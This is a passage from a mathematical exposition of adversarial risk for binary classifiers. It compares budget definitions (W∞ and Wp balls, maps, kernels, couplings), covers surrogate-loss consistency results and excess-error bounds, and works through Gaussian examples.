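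| R_ker = R_coup | Disintegration | A has a probability under every perturbed distribution |
| R_coup = R_W∞ | A limit of couplings respects the budget | Labels stay fixed; moves of exactly ε are allowed |
| R_W∞ ≤ R_ε | The coupling bound on p′(A) | A⊕ε and Aᶜ⊕ε have probabilities under p₀ and p₁ |

None of the links requires densities, and any complete separable metric space could replace ℝᵈ. The first link is the hard one and relies on the measurable selection theorem from the previous section, which also shows that a pair of maps attains the supremum in every definition.

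The risk in this chain is the Minkowski version. If the adversary's distributions instead had to satisfy the strict inequality W∞(p,p′) < ε, the supremum of p′(A) would be the probability of the open expansion of A, which is the limit of p(A⊕δ) as δ rises to ε.

The chain also identifies all the best kernels. For label 0, the shortfall of a kernel κ₀ from the best possible error is

p₀(A⊕ε) − ∫ κ₀(x,A) dp₀(x) = ∫ over A⊕ε of [1 − κ₀(x,A)] dp₀(x),

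because an input outside A⊕ε cannot reach A. The shortfall is zero exactly when κ₀(x,A) = 1 for p₀-almost every x in A⊕ε. From −0.3 in the Gaussian example, for instance, the adversary can draw x′ in any way it likes from [0,0.2]. Meunier and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for their losses: a distribution Q is optimal exactly when some coupling produces it and almost surely moves x to a point with the greatest loss within reach.

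### A second route through capacities

Pydi and Jog's capacity argument for Lebesgue measurable regions is a second proof of R_W∞ = R_ε in ℝᵈ. It uses the set function v(A) = p(A⊕ε), the largest probability that the adversary can give to A. v is not a probability distribution, because an input that the adversary can move into either of two disjoint sets counts fully towards both.

Peter Huber and Volker Strassen developed the theory of such functions in 1973 for statistical tests between two imprecisely known distributions. Besides the two continuity properties already mentioned, a capacity must have v(∅) = 0 and v(ℝᵈ) = 1 and never decrease when the set grows. It is 2-alternating, or submodular in Pydi's terminology, if

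v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

The inequality for v follows from two facts about expansions. A point is within ε of A ∪ B exactly when it is within ε of A or of B, so (A ∪ B)⊕ε = A⊕ε ∪ B⊕ε. A point within ε of A ∩ B is within ε of both sets, so (A ∩ B)⊕ε ⊆ A⊕ε ∩ B⊕ε. Therefore

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ p(A⊕ε ∪ B⊕ε) + p(A⊕ε ∩ B⊕ε) = p(A⊕ε) + p(B⊕ε),

which is v(A) + v(B). The second fact is only an inclusion, because a point can be close to A and to B without being close to any point they share. If p puts all its mass at 0 and ε = 0.5, the sets A = {−0.5} and B = {0.5} give 1 + 0 on the left and 1 + 1 on the right.

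Not every set of distributions has this property. Take four points a, b, c and d. Let one distribution put ½ on a and ½ on d, let another put ½ on b and ½ on c, and let v(S) be the larger of the two probabilities of a set S. For A = {a,b} and B = {a,c}, v(A) + v(B) = ½ + ½ = 1, but v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) = 1 + ½ = 1.5. Adding all mixtures of the two distributions does not change v, so even a convex and compact set can violate the inequality. The inequality does hold for W∞ balls, and Huber and Strassen had already found that it holds for total variation balls and a few others.

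This proof uses ℝᵈ to show that v is continuous along decreasing sequences of closed sets. Let F₁ ⊇ F₂ ⊇ … be closed sets with intersection F, and let x be within ε of every Fₙ. Choose xₙ in Fₙ with ‖xₙ − x‖₂ ≤ ε. The closed ε-ball around x is compact, so a subsequence converges to a point within ε of x. The limit lies in every Fₙ and hence in F. This argument fails in infinite dimensions. Let e₁, e₂, … be perpendicular unit vectors in a Hilbert space, with p concentrated at 0 and ε = 1. The sets Fₙ = {eₙ, eₙ₊₁, …} are closed and v(Fₙ) = 1 for every n, but their intersection is empty. The selection proof does not require finite dimension.

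Huber and Strassen's lemma then gives the distribution ν described in the previous section, with ν(A) = v(A) and ν(B) ≤ v(B) for every other set B. These inequalities imply W∞(p,ν) ≤ ε by a known characterization of W∞ that compares the probabilities of sets with those of their expansions, without using couplings.

The case of finitely many target points shows where ν comes from. Suppose every input can reach at least one of the points s₁, …, sₙ, listed so that the points of A come first. Let Sᵢ be the set of the first i points, with S₀ empty, and define

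ν({sᵢ}) = v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁).

Adding these terms over the points of A gives ν(A) = v(A). For any other set B of target points and any sᵢ in B, the 2-alternating inequality applied to Sᵢ₋₁ and B ∩ Sᵢ gives

v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁) ≤ v(B ∩ Sᵢ) − v(B ∩ Sᵢ₋₁).

Summing over the points of B gives ν(B) ≤ v(B).

In this case, a map that sends each input to the first listed point within reach produces ν, because v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁) is the probability that an input can reach sᵢ but none of the earlier points. For example, let p put ⅓ on each of 0, 1 and 2, with ε = 1 and A = {0}. The order 0, 1, 2 gives ν mass ⅔ at 0 and ⅓ at 1, while the order 0, 2, 1 puts the remaining ⅓ at 2. Both distributions give A the greatest possible probability, ⅔.

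The capacity approach adds little for Lebesgue measurable regions. Without densities, v(A) may be undefined. If densities exist and ε > 0, the dense-sequence map from the previous section already gives A the probability p(A⊕ε). The capacity approach is more useful when the classifier is not fixed in advance, because Huber and Strassen's theorems on optimal tests then apply directly to the two W∞ balls.

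### An adversary who does not see the label

All these definitions let the adversary use a different strategy for each class. Pydi and Jog say explicitly that the adversary chooses κ_y(x,·) after observing both x and y. Mądry and colleagues make the same assumption in their training formula, which maximises the loss with the true label y held fixed. The assumption fits a spammer, who knows that the message is spam, better than it fits someone who tampers with sensor readings without knowing what the sensor is detecting.

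A label-blind adversary has to use one kernel κ for both classes. Suppose that it knows p₀ and p₁, which have densities, and write w₀ = T/(T+1) and w₁ = 1/(T+1). If it sends an input at x into A with probability q, the resulting contribution to the error is

q·w₀p₀(x) + (1 − q)·w₁p₁(x).

This is linear in q, so randomising does not help. If x can reach both A and Aᶜ, the best choice gives the larger of w₀p₀(x) and w₁p₁(x), whereas an adversary who sees the label gets their sum. If x can reach only one of the two regions, neither adversary has a choice to make. The label-blind risk is therefore

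R_blind(A) = R_ε(A) − ∫ over A⊕ε ∩ (Aᶜ)⊕ε of min(w₀p₀(x), w₁p₁(x)) dx.

In the Gaussian example the integral is Φ(1.5) − Φ(1) ≈ 0.092, which is the gap between 0.309 and the risk of 0.217 found earlier for a single map. Randomising therefore does not raise the risk above 0.217. The label-blind adversary changes the classifier's answer wherever it can, which also corrects some errors. For example, it moves a label-0 input at 0.2 from the wrong side of the boundary to the correct side.

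Integrating the same minimum over the whole space gives the Bayes risk, so hiding the label lowers the adversarial risk by at most the Bayes risk. If the input determines the label, the Bayes risk is zero and hiding the label makes no difference to an adversary who knows the two distributions.

A label-blind adversary cannot choose p₀′ and p₁′ separately from the two W∞ balls. For example, N(−0.5,1) and N(0.5,1) are each within W∞ distance 0.5 of the original class, but no single kernel with budget 0.5 produces both. If such a kernel existed, the label-blind risk of A would be at least 0.309.

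What the adversary knows about the input can matter as well. An adversary who doesn't see x can still add a shift s with |s| ≤ 0.5 to every input, and may choose s at random. For the Gaussian classifier, an adversary who sees only the label can still reach an error rate of 0.309, by shifting label-0 inputs right by 0.5 and label-1 inputs left by 0.5. An adversary who sees neither x nor y causes an error rate of ½Φ(−1 + s) + ½Φ(−1 − s) for a fixed s. This is greatest at s = ±0.5, where it equals the 0.188 of the coin toss.

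| | Sees the label | Does not see the label |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the input | 0.309 | 0.217 |
| Does not see the input | 0.309 | 0.188 |

The first column has equal entries because A is a half-line, so the same direction is harmful for every input of a class. For other regions, the harmful direction can also depend on the input. If half the label-0 inputs are at −1 and half at 1, and A = [−0.5,0.5], an adversary who sees the input can move all of them into A with a budget of 0.5. A shift common to all inputs can move only half of them into A, whether the adversary fixes the shift or draws it at random.

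## From the 0-1 loss to general and surrogate losses

With the 0-1 loss, the adversary always has a transport map that reaches the worst case. The losses used in training take a continuous range of values, so a map can come close to the worst case without reaching it.

### The worst-case loss and its level sets

Fix a classifier, and let L_y(x) ≥ 0 be its loss at position x when the correct label is y. The expected-supremum risk is

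R_sup(L) = E[ sup over ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε of L_y(x′) ],

where the mean is over labelled examples (x,y). For the 0-1 loss this is the expansion risk R_ε(A).

A supremum of countably many Borel functions is Borel, because the set where it exceeds a number t is a countable union of Borel sets. Here the supremum runs over uncountably many positions x′. It exceeds t exactly when some allowed x′ has a loss above t, so

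{x : worst-case loss > t} = {x′ : L_y(x′) > t}⊕ε.

The right-hand side is a Minkowski expansion, so the indicator of the half-cylinder region is a Borel loss whose worst case is not Borel.

Pydi and Jog therefore work with upper semi-analytic losses, for which the set {L_y > t} is analytic for every t. Every Borel function is upper semi-analytic, and every upper semi-analytic function is universally measurable. Their introduction reverses the relation to Borel functions, but their proofs use it correctly. The indicator of the expanded half-cylinder region is upper semi-analytic but not Borel. A set is Borel if both it and its complement are analytic, so the indicator of the region's complement is not upper semi-analytic.

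If a loss is upper semi-analytic, its worst case over perturbations is too, because the expansion of an analytic set is a projection of an analytic set, and projections of analytic sets are analytic. R_sup is therefore well defined for every such loss.

Meunier and colleagues assume upper semicontinuity, a stronger condition that requires the level set {L_y ≥ t} to be closed for every t. Continuous losses and the indicator of [0,∞) satisfy it, but the indicator of (0,∞) does not.

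Pydi and Jog also claim that R_sup is well defined for every Lebesgue measurable loss on ℝᵈ. The claim is false for the same reason as their claim about Lebesgue measurable regions, since the indicator of a region is a loss. But it is true if the classes have densities and ε > 0. The porosity argument then applies to {L_y > t} for every rational t, so open and closed balls give the same worst-case loss at almost every input.

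### Equal values without semicontinuity

Pydi and Jog's theorem for general losses has two parts:

- If the loss is upper semi-analytic in x for each label, then R_sup = R_W∞.
- If it is also upper semicontinuous in x, then R_sup = R_map = R_ker = R_W∞.

Upper semicontinuity is an odd requirement for the second part, because the 0-1 loss of a nonconstant classifier violates it and all four risks still agree. The paper's proof of the first part shows that the four values are equal without it.

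The coupling bound for the 0-1 loss carries over and gives R_W∞ ≤ R_sup, because the loss at x′ is almost surely at most the worst-case loss at x. In the other direction, the selection theorem used earlier for transport maps supplies, for every δ > 0, a universally measurable map m_δ that moves no point further than ε and satisfies

L_y(m_δ(x)) ≥ worst-case loss at x − δ

wherever the worst-case loss is finite. (Where it is infinite, the theorem gives a loss of at least 1/δ instead.) If the worst-case loss is finite almost everywhere, the mean loss under these maps is at least R_sup − δ. Letting δ shrink to 0 gives R_W∞ ≥ R_sup.

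But m_δ is already a transport map within the budget, so the same inequality gives R_map ≥ R_sup. Together with the earlier inequalities between maps, kernels and W∞ balls, this gives

R_sup ≤ R_map ≤ R_ker ≤ R_W∞ ≤ R_sup.

All four values therefore agree for every upper semi-analytic loss if the adversary may use universally measurable maps. Pydi and Jog's definition for general losses allows such maps, since it only requires each map to be measurable with respect to the distribution of its class. Restricting the adversary to Borel maps would not change the value, as with the 0-1 loss. Pydi and Jog's summary of equivalences for general losses therefore gives a condition that is sufficient but stronger than necessary.

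### When the adversary attains the worst case

Upper semicontinuity ensures that the adversary has an optimal strategy and not just a sequence of increasingly good ones. Consider the loss for label 0 given by

L₀(x′) = x′ if 0 ≤ x′ < 1, and L₀(x′) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose every input is at x = 0.5 with label 0, and ε = 0.5, so the adversary can move the input anywhere in [0,1]. The worst-case loss is 1, because the loss approaches 1 as the position approaches 1 from below. But the loss at 1 itself is 0, so no allowed position has a loss of 1. The map that sends 0.5 to 1 − δ has risk 1 − δ, and letting δ shrink to 0 gives R_map = 1. Randomising does not attain 1 either, since the mean of losses below 1 is also below 1. All four risks equal 1, but no map, kernel or distribution in the W∞ ball attains this value.

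The loss is Borel but not upper semicontinuous, since {L₀ ≥ ½} = [½,1) is not closed. Changing L₀(1) from 0 to 1 makes it upper semicontinuous. The risk remains 1, and the map that sends 0.5 to 1 now attains it.

Assuming densities makes the three set expansions equivalent, but it does not guarantee that an optimal attack exists. If x is uniform on [0,1] and we use the original loss, the worst-case loss is min(x + 0.5, 1), which has mean 0.875. For every x ≥ 0.5, an attack can get arbitrarily close to the worst-case loss of 1 but cannot reach it, so no attack has a mean loss of exactly 0.875.

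In ℝᵈ, the closed ε-ball around x is compact, so an upper semicontinuous function attains its maximum on it. Another part of the selection theorem then provides a universally measurable map that sends each x to a point in its ball where the maximum is attained. More generally, when the risk is finite, an optimal strategy exists exactly when the loss attains its supremum over the ball around almost every x. The 0-1 loss therefore needs no semicontinuity, because a loss with finitely many values always attains its supremum.

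Pydi and Jog state the attainment result for all complete separable metric spaces and call the closed balls compact, but closed balls are not compact in every such space. In a separable Hilbert space with perpendicular unit vectors e₁, e₂, …, let the loss be 1 − 1/n at eₙ and 0 elsewhere. This loss is upper semicontinuous because every subset of {e₁, e₂, …} is closed. Its supremum over the closed ball of radius ε = 1 around the origin is 1, but no point has a loss of 1. The four values are still equal there because the argument with m_δ does not use compactness.

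### Surrogate losses and the linear case

Training algorithms replace the 0-1 loss with a continuous surrogate. The classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts 1 when the score is positive, so A = {f > 0}. The surrogate loss is φ(f(x)) for label 1 and φ(−f(x)) for label 0, where φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing and tends to 0 as its argument grows. The hinge loss φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z), used in support vector machines, and the exponential loss φ(z) = e^(−z) are convex examples.

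If f is Borel, so is the surrogate loss, and the definitions by maps, kernels, couplings and suprema all give the same surrogate risk for a fixed classifier. If f is continuous, as the usual neural networks are, the surrogate loss is also continuous, and the adversary has an optimal map.

For a linear score f(x) = ⟨w,x⟩ + b with w ≠ 0, the worst case has a formula. Let σ = 1 for label 1 and σ = −1 for label 0, so that the loss is φ(σf(x)). A shift v changes σf(x) by σ⟨w,v⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at least −ε‖w‖₂ when ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε, with equality for v = −σεw/‖w‖₂. Since φ never increases,

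worst-case loss = φ(σf(x) − ε‖w‖₂).

The adversary reduces every input's score margin by the same amount. A single gradient step of length ε finds the worst shift exactly, because the gradient of f is w everywhere. For nonlinear networks, one-step methods may not find the worst shift. Pydi notes that these methods amount to a Taylor approximation of the adversarial risk.

In the Gaussian example, let f(x) = x and use the hinge loss. Without an adversary, the mean loss is 0.399. With ε = 0.5, the loss for label 1 becomes max(0, 1.5 − x). Its mean under N(1,1) is 0.5·Φ(0.5) + 0.352 ≈ 0.698, and label 0 gives the same value. The score 2x has the same decision region as f, and therefore the same adversarial 0-1 risk of 0.309, but its adversarial hinge risk is 0.798.

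### Minimising the surrogate can give the wrong classifier

In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) ask whether minimising the adversarial surrogate risk also minimises the adversarial 0-1 risk. They call a loss φ adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, the adversarial 0-1 risk approaches its minimum along every sequence of scores whose adversarial surrogate risk does.

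The hinge loss fails this test on the Gaussian example if the budget is raised to ε = 1.5. The adversary can then shift both classes to N(0,1), where the inputs carry no information about the label, so every classifier has an adversarial 0-1 risk of at least ½. Constant classifiers attain this bound. The adversarial hinge risk is at least 1 for every score, because max(0, 1 − z) and max(0, 1 + z) average at least 1 for every z. The risk of the scores fₙ(x) = x/n approaches this minimum, since their worst-case loss for label 1 is max(0, 1 − (x − 1.5)/n), whose mean tends to 1 as n grows, and similarly for label 0. But every fₙ has the decision region (0,∞), whose adversarial 0-1 risk is Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.691, about 0.191 above the minimum of ½.

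The problem arises because the scores shrink towards 0, where their sign barely affects the continuous loss but still determines the classifier's answer. Frank and Niles-Weed use a more extreme example, adapted from work by Laurent Meunier and colleagues, in which both classes are uniform on the same ball and a perturbation can move any input to any other. A score of 1/n at the centre and −1/n elsewhere gives a 0-1 risk of 1, although the minimum is ½.

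To describe which losses avoid this, let η be the probability that a point has label 1. The lowest mean surrogate loss at that point is

C_φ(η) = inf over z of [η·φ(z) + (1 − η)·φ(−z)].

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that φ is adversarially consistent exactly when C_φ(½) < φ(0). This means that when both labels are equally likely, some nonzero score must have strictly lower expected surrogate loss than a score of 0.

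No convex loss satisfies this condition, because convexity gives ½φ(z) + ½φ(−z) ≥ φ(0). Without an adversary, a convex loss only needs a negative derivative at 0, so the hinge, exponential and logistic losses qualify in that setting but not in the adversarial one. The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − z/ρ)), satisfies the condition, since C_φ(½) = ½ and φ(0) = 1. So does the shifted sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(z−τ)) for τ > 0. The unshifted sigmoid, with τ = 0, is not convex but still fails, because φ(z) + φ(−z) = 1 for every z, so C_φ(½) = φ(0) = ½.

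The proof that the condition suffices runs as follows:

1. A minimax theorem provides distributions p₀* and p₁* in the W∞ balls around p₀ and p₁ whose lowest ordinary surrogate risk equals the lowest adversarial surrogate risk. They describe an optimal attack.
2. Let fₙ be scores whose adversarial surrogate risk approaches the minimum. Their ordinary surrogate risk under p₀* and p₁* lies between the minimum and their adversarial risk, so it approaches the minimum too. The optimal attack is therefore nearly the worst attack on fₙ.
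3. If C_φ(½) < φ(0), there is a c > 0 such that a score between −c and c is worse than the best score by at least a fixed amount, whatever η is. The share of perturbed inputs with such scores must therefore tend to 0.
4. If a label-1 input can reach a point with a score of 0 or less, its worst-case surrogate loss is at least φ(0). The optimal attack almost achieves that loss, so it moves the input to a score of at most c, except with vanishing probability. By step 3 this score is almost always below −c, which is an error. The same argument applies to label 0.
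5. The optimal attack therefore causes nearly all the errors that any attack on fₙ could cause. The condition also makes φ consistent without an adversary, so the 0-1 risk of fₙ under p₀* and p₁* approaches its minimum. That minimum cannot exceed the lowest adversarial 0-1 risk, so fₙ must approach the lowest adversarial 0-1 risk.

### Bounds on the excess error

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proves several bounds on how small the surrogate risk must be for the error rate to be close to optimal, which consistency alone does not establish. Let Δ be the excess surrogate risk, the amount by which the adversarial surrogate risk of f exceeds its minimum. Let η* be the probability of label 1 at a perturbed position under an optimal attack on the surrogate, and let D(m) = φ(0) − C_φ(½ − m). The table gives upper bounds on the excess adversarial 0-1 risk.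 The constant 2.618 is (3 + √5)/2, and the ρ-margin bound comes from Frank and Niles-Weed.

| Assumption | Bound |
|---|---|
| ρ-margin loss, any distributions | Δ |
| Adversarially consistent φ, any distributions | 2.618·Δ/D(0) |
| η* is almost always at least m away from ½, and D(m) > 0 | 2.618·Δ/D(m) |
| The lowest adversarial 0-1 risk is 0, and φ(0) > 0 | Δ/φ(0) |

The ρ-margin bound holds because the ρ-margin loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss and the two losses have the same minimum adversarial risk. The minimums are equal by the minimax theorems, since C_φ(η) = min(η, 1 − η) for the ρ-margin loss, which is also the lowest error rate at a point. Subtracting the common minimum from both risks gives the bound. Frank's general bound would give the ρ-margin loss a constant of 5.24 instead of 1, so the general bound is not always tight. For the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, the constant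 is about 11.3, and it grows without limit as τ approaches 0.

The constant 2.618 comes from balancing two cases. Suppose some allowed perturbation would make a label-1 input an error, but the optimal attack leaves it with a positive score. If that score is at least some threshold β, the attack falls short of the worst-case surrogate loss by at least φ(0) − φ(β), and this shortfall bounds the missed error up to a constant. If the score is between 0 and β, the shortfall may be tiny, but the score is too close to 0 to be optimal, and its expected surrogate loss exceeds the minimum by at least φ(β) − C_φ(½ − m). This gap must bound both the missed error and any ordinary excess error. Frank chooses β so that the two cases give the same constant.

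The bound with m > 0 can apply to convex losses. In one of Frank's examples, x is uniform on [−1−δ,−δ] and [δ,1+δ], and label 1 has probability ¼ on the left interval and ¾ on the right. If ε ≤ δ, leaving every input in place is an optimal attack, so m = ¼. For the hinge loss, D(¼) = ½, and the excess error is at most 5.24Δ.

The gap between η* and ½ must hold after the attack. Even data without label noise may violate this. Suppose label-0 inputs are uniform on [−0.2,0], label-1 inputs are uniform on [0,0.2], and ε = 0.5. Position then determines the label almost surely, but the adversary can shift both classes onto [−0.1,0.1], where η* = ½ everywhere. Frank leaves open which conditions on the original data guarantee a gap after the attack.

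### Uniqueness of the best classifier

No convex loss is consistent for every distribution, but convex losses can be consistent for a particular distribution, depending on whether its best classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Frank calls two optimal regions A₁ and A₂ equivalent up to degeneracy if every region that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ is also optimal. The best classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal regions are equivalent in this sense.

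For instance, suppose the classes are more than 2ε apart on the line. Every threshold in the part of the gap that no perturbed input can reach is optimal, and so is every region that contains one of the resulting half-lines and is contained in another. In the example with inputs on [−0.2,0.2], by contrast, the empty set and the whole line both have the lowest risk, ½, but the half-line (0,∞), which lies between them, has risk 1.

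*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* gives the main result. If the data have densities, a loss that is consistent without an adversary and has C_φ(½) = φ(0) is adversarially consistent for those data exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Equivalently, the points where η* = ½ have probability 0 under some optimal attack.

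In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.5, the optimal attack shifts the classes to N(−0.5,1) and N(0.5,1), and η* equals ½ only at 0. Minimising the adversarial hinge risk therefore leads to the lowest adversarial 0-1 risk. When ε ≥ 1, the adversary can make the two classes coincide, so uniqueness and consistency both fail.

Frank also gives a rate for convex losses in the unique case. Let h(z) be the probability, under an optimal attack on the surrogate with no mass at η* = ½, that η* lies within z of ½, and let H be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below h. Define Ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C_φ((1+θ)/2) and let s be the solution of Ψ(s) = Δ/6. Then

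excess adversarial 0-1 risk ≤ 6·(s + √(2e·H(s)·ln(1/(2H(s))))),

where e ≈ 2.718. The derivation gives this form for H(s) ≤ 1/(2e) ≈ 0.18, and only a trivial bound above that. Uniqueness ensures that H(s) tends to 0 with s, so the bound tends to 0 as training improves. If much of the perturbed data has nearly balanced labels, H rises steeply and the bound is weak.

For the hinge loss Ψ(θ) = θ, so s = Δ/6. In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.5, η*(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and a direct calculation shows that h is concave with slope 2.82 at 0. The lowest adversarial hinge risk is 2·0.309 ≈ 0.617, so the score f(x) = x has Δ ≈ 0.081, although its decision region is optimal. The bound is uninformative at this value of Δ, because it falls below 0.691, the largest excess error possible in this example, only when Δ is below about 0.0007.

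For small Δ, the bound in this example shrinks roughly like √Δ, apart from a logarithmic factor. For the exponential loss, Ψ(θ) is close to θ²/2 near 0, so the bound shrinks more slowly, roughly like the fourth root of Δ. Frank attributes the factor 6 to the method of proof and leaves open whether the bounds are optimal.

Another way to make convex losses work is to change the threshold after training. Frank cites a 2023 bound for convex losses by Justin Li and Matus Telgarsky that allows the best threshold in place of 0. In the Gaussian example with ε = 1.5, applying a threshold far to one side to the scores x/n gives almost every input the same label, which lowers the adversarial 0-1 risk from 0.691 to nearly ½.

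## Average and penalised budgets in distributionally robust risk

A hard budget limits every move separately. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which plans for the worst distribution near a reference one, more often limits only the average move. For a finite p ≥ 1, the Wp risk of a region A is

R_p(A) = sup of [T·p₀′(A) + p₁′(Aᶜ)] / (T+1),

where the supremum is over all p₀′ and p₁′ with Wp(p₀,p₀′) ≤ ε and Wp(p₁,p₁′) ≤ ε. Pydi gives the same definition for general losses. Replacing Wp by W∞ gives the risk that equals the expansion risk R_ε(A).

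The finite-p constraint requires some coupling to have a mean p-th power distance of at most εᵖ, so a few inputs can move far if most do not move. For a W₂ ball of radius 0.5 around the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the limit on the mean squared distance is 0.5² = 0.25. Two images are at most √3072 ≈ 55.4 apart, so replacing one adds at most 3072/50,000 ≈ 0.061 to the mean. The adversary could therefore replace any four images completely.

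### A smaller p makes the adversary stronger

Let D = ‖x′ − x‖₂ be the distance moved under some coupling. For p ≤ q, Jensen's inequality gives

(E Dᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ (E D^q)^(1/q) ≤ ess sup D.

Taking the infimum over couplings proves the ordering stated earlier, Wp ≤ W_q ≤ W∞. Every distribution within ε of p₀ in W_q is therefore also within ε in Wp, so the ball for the smaller exponent is the larger one, and

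R_ε(A) ≤ R_q(A) ≤ R_p(A).

Pydi's dissertation prints the inequality between the distances backwards, as W∞ ≤ W_q ≤ Wp, but the inclusions between the balls and the order of the risks are correct. Pydi and Jog gave the correct inequality in 2019. They also note that any lower bound on the hard-budget risk also holds for the Wp risk at the same radius, and any upper bound on the Wp risk also holds for the hard-budget risk.

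Their example of a strict inequality needs correcting. In it, label-0 inputs are uniform on [0,1], label-1 inputs are all at 0, the priors are equal and ε = ¾. They give ½ as the lowest W₁ risk of any classifier and ⅜ as the lowest hard-budget risk. But the hard-budget adversary can move every input of both classes to 0.5, so the lowest hard-budget risk is also ½.

With the budget halved to ⅜, the example shows a difference between the hard-budget and W₁ adversaries. A classifier that does not predict 1 on all of [−⅜,⅜] gets every label-1 input wrong under a hard-budget attack, so its risk is at least ½. If it does predict 1 there, the hard-budget adversary can cause errors on all label-0 inputs up to ¾, so the lowest hard-budget risk is ½ · ¾ = ⅜. A W₁ adversary can make the classes identical by moving each label-0 input from x to x/2 and spreading the label-1 inputs uniformly over [0,½].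 Each class then moves a mean distance of ¼, which is within the budget, and no classifier has a risk below ½.

### Attacking the nearest inputs first

Against a fixed region A, the best attack under the 0-1 loss is greedy. Write r(x) for the distance from x to A. Moving a label-0 input into A costs at least r(x)ᵖ and gains one error, wherever the input started. The adversary therefore moves the nearest inputs first and stops when it has spent the budget, at the reach t that solves

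∫ over r(x) ≤ t of r(x)ᵖ dp₀(x) = εᵖ.

The error rate on label 0 is then p₀(r(x) ≤ t). If A does not contain its boundary points, the adversary aims slightly past the boundary and only approaches this value.

In the Gaussian example, the reach t solves ∫₀ᵗ uᵖ·n(u − 1) du = 0.5ᵖ, where n is the standard normal density, and the error rate is Φ(t − 1). By symmetry, this is also the error rate on label 1. The last column of the table gives the hinge risk of the score f(x) = x, which is easy to compute with the dual formula below.

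| Adversary, ε = 0.5 | Reach t | 0-1 risk | Hinge risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.159 | 0.399 |
| W∞ | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.698 |
| W₂ | 1.247 | 0.597 | 0.774 |
| W₁ | 1.645 | 0.741 | 0.899 |

Both average budgets raise the classifier's error above ½. A W₁ radius of 1.083 or a W₂ radius of 1.387 is enough to make it misclassify every input, which no hard budget can do in this example.

Comparing the budgets at equal radii is unfair, though. A hard budget of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.309. The attack that reaches this risk with the least movement shifts inputs by only 0.040 on average, because most of them stay where they are, and its root mean square distance is 0.117. A W₁ ball of radius 0.040 or a W₂ ball of radius 0.117 already gives the same risk, so replacing a hard budget with an average one requires a new radius.

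The gap is widest for small budgets, because moving inputs next to the boundary uses almost none of the budget. If each class has density m at the boundary, a small hard budget adds about mε to the risk, a W₂ budget adds about (3m²ε²)^(1/3), and a W₁ budget adds about √(2mε). At ε = 0.01, the Gaussian risk rises from 0.159 to 0.161 under W∞, to 0.185 under W₂ and to 0.231 under W₁. The nonlocal perimeter gave the hard-budget risk a finite slope at ε = 0, but it has no counterpart for the W₁ and W₂ budgets.

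Under an average budget, transport maps and kernels can also give different adversarial risks. Suppose that all label-0 inputs sit at one point, at distance 1 from A, and ε = 0.5. The adversary can move half of the mass to A under W₁ and a quarter under W₂. A kernel can split the mass this way, but a map must move all of it or none, and moving all of it would exceed the budget. In a class of N equally weighted examples the difference is small, because the greedy attack splits at most one of them.

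### The dual formula

The greedy attack is a special case of a general formula. For a bounded Borel loss L, a distribution μ and ε > 0,

sup over Wp(μ,μ′) ≤ ε of E_μ′[L] = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γεᵖ + E_μ[ sup over x′ of (L(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖₂ᵖ) ] }.

The number γ acts as a price for distance. One direction holds because, for any coupling within the budget, the mean of L(x′) is at most γεᵖ plus the mean of L(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖₂ᵖ. The other direction takes three steps:

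1. Let V(s) be the largest mean loss the adversary can cause at a mean cost of at most s. Mixing two couplings averages their losses and their costs, so V is concave.
2. At s = εᵖ, a concave and non-decreasing function has a supporting line of some slope γ ≥ 0, so V(s′) ≤ V(s) + γ(s′ − s) for every s′. An adversary who pays γ per unit of cost therefore nets at most V(s) − γs.
3. That adversary has no shared limit to respect, so it can choose the best x′ for each x separately. The measurable selection theorem used for transport maps shows that its best net result is the mean of the pointwise suprema. The right-hand side of the formula is therefore at most V(εᵖ).

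For the 0-1 loss, the inner supremum is max(0, 1 − γ·r(x)ᵖ). Moving x increases the penalised objective only if r(x) is below γ^(−1/p), so setting γ = t^(−p) recovers the greedy attack with reach t.

For any t > ε, the formula also bounds the error rate on label 0 by (ε/t)ᵖ + p₀(r(x) < t). The first term vanishes as p → ∞, and t can then shrink to ε, so the Wp risk falls to the closed-expansion risk, which is not always the W∞ risk. In the earlier example with all label-0 inputs at 0, ε = 0.5 and A = (0.5,∞), the Wp adversary can move almost all of the mass just past 0.5, so the error rate on label 0 is 1 for every finite p but 0 under W∞. When the class distributions have densities, the Wp risk does converge to the W∞ risk, but slowly. The Gaussian risk is still about 0.391 at p = 10.

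The table shows that the hinge loss is less sensitive to an average budget than the 0-1 loss. Moving an input by one unit raises its hinge loss by at most one, so a W₁ budget of 0.5 raises the mean hinge loss by at most 0.5. The adversary reaches this bound by shifting half of the label-1 inputs, those below 1, one unit to the left and making the corresponding shift for label 0.

The exponential loss e^(−z) has unbounded slope. In the Gaussian example, its mean is 0.607 without an adversary and exactly 1 under the hard budget. Under any Wp budget with finite p, the mean is infinite, because the adversary can move a share δ of the mass by ε·δ^(−1/p), and δ·exp(ε·δ^(−1/p)) grows without bound as δ shrinks. A loss that works in ordinary adversarial training may therefore be unusable with an average budget.

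### Charging for distance instead of limiting it

The inner expression of the dual formula can itself serve as a definition of risk. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) uses this definition, in which the adversary may choose any distribution but γ times the squared distance is subtracted from the expected loss. By weak duality, adding γε² to a trained model's penalised risk gives an upper bound on that same model's W₂ risk at every radius ε.

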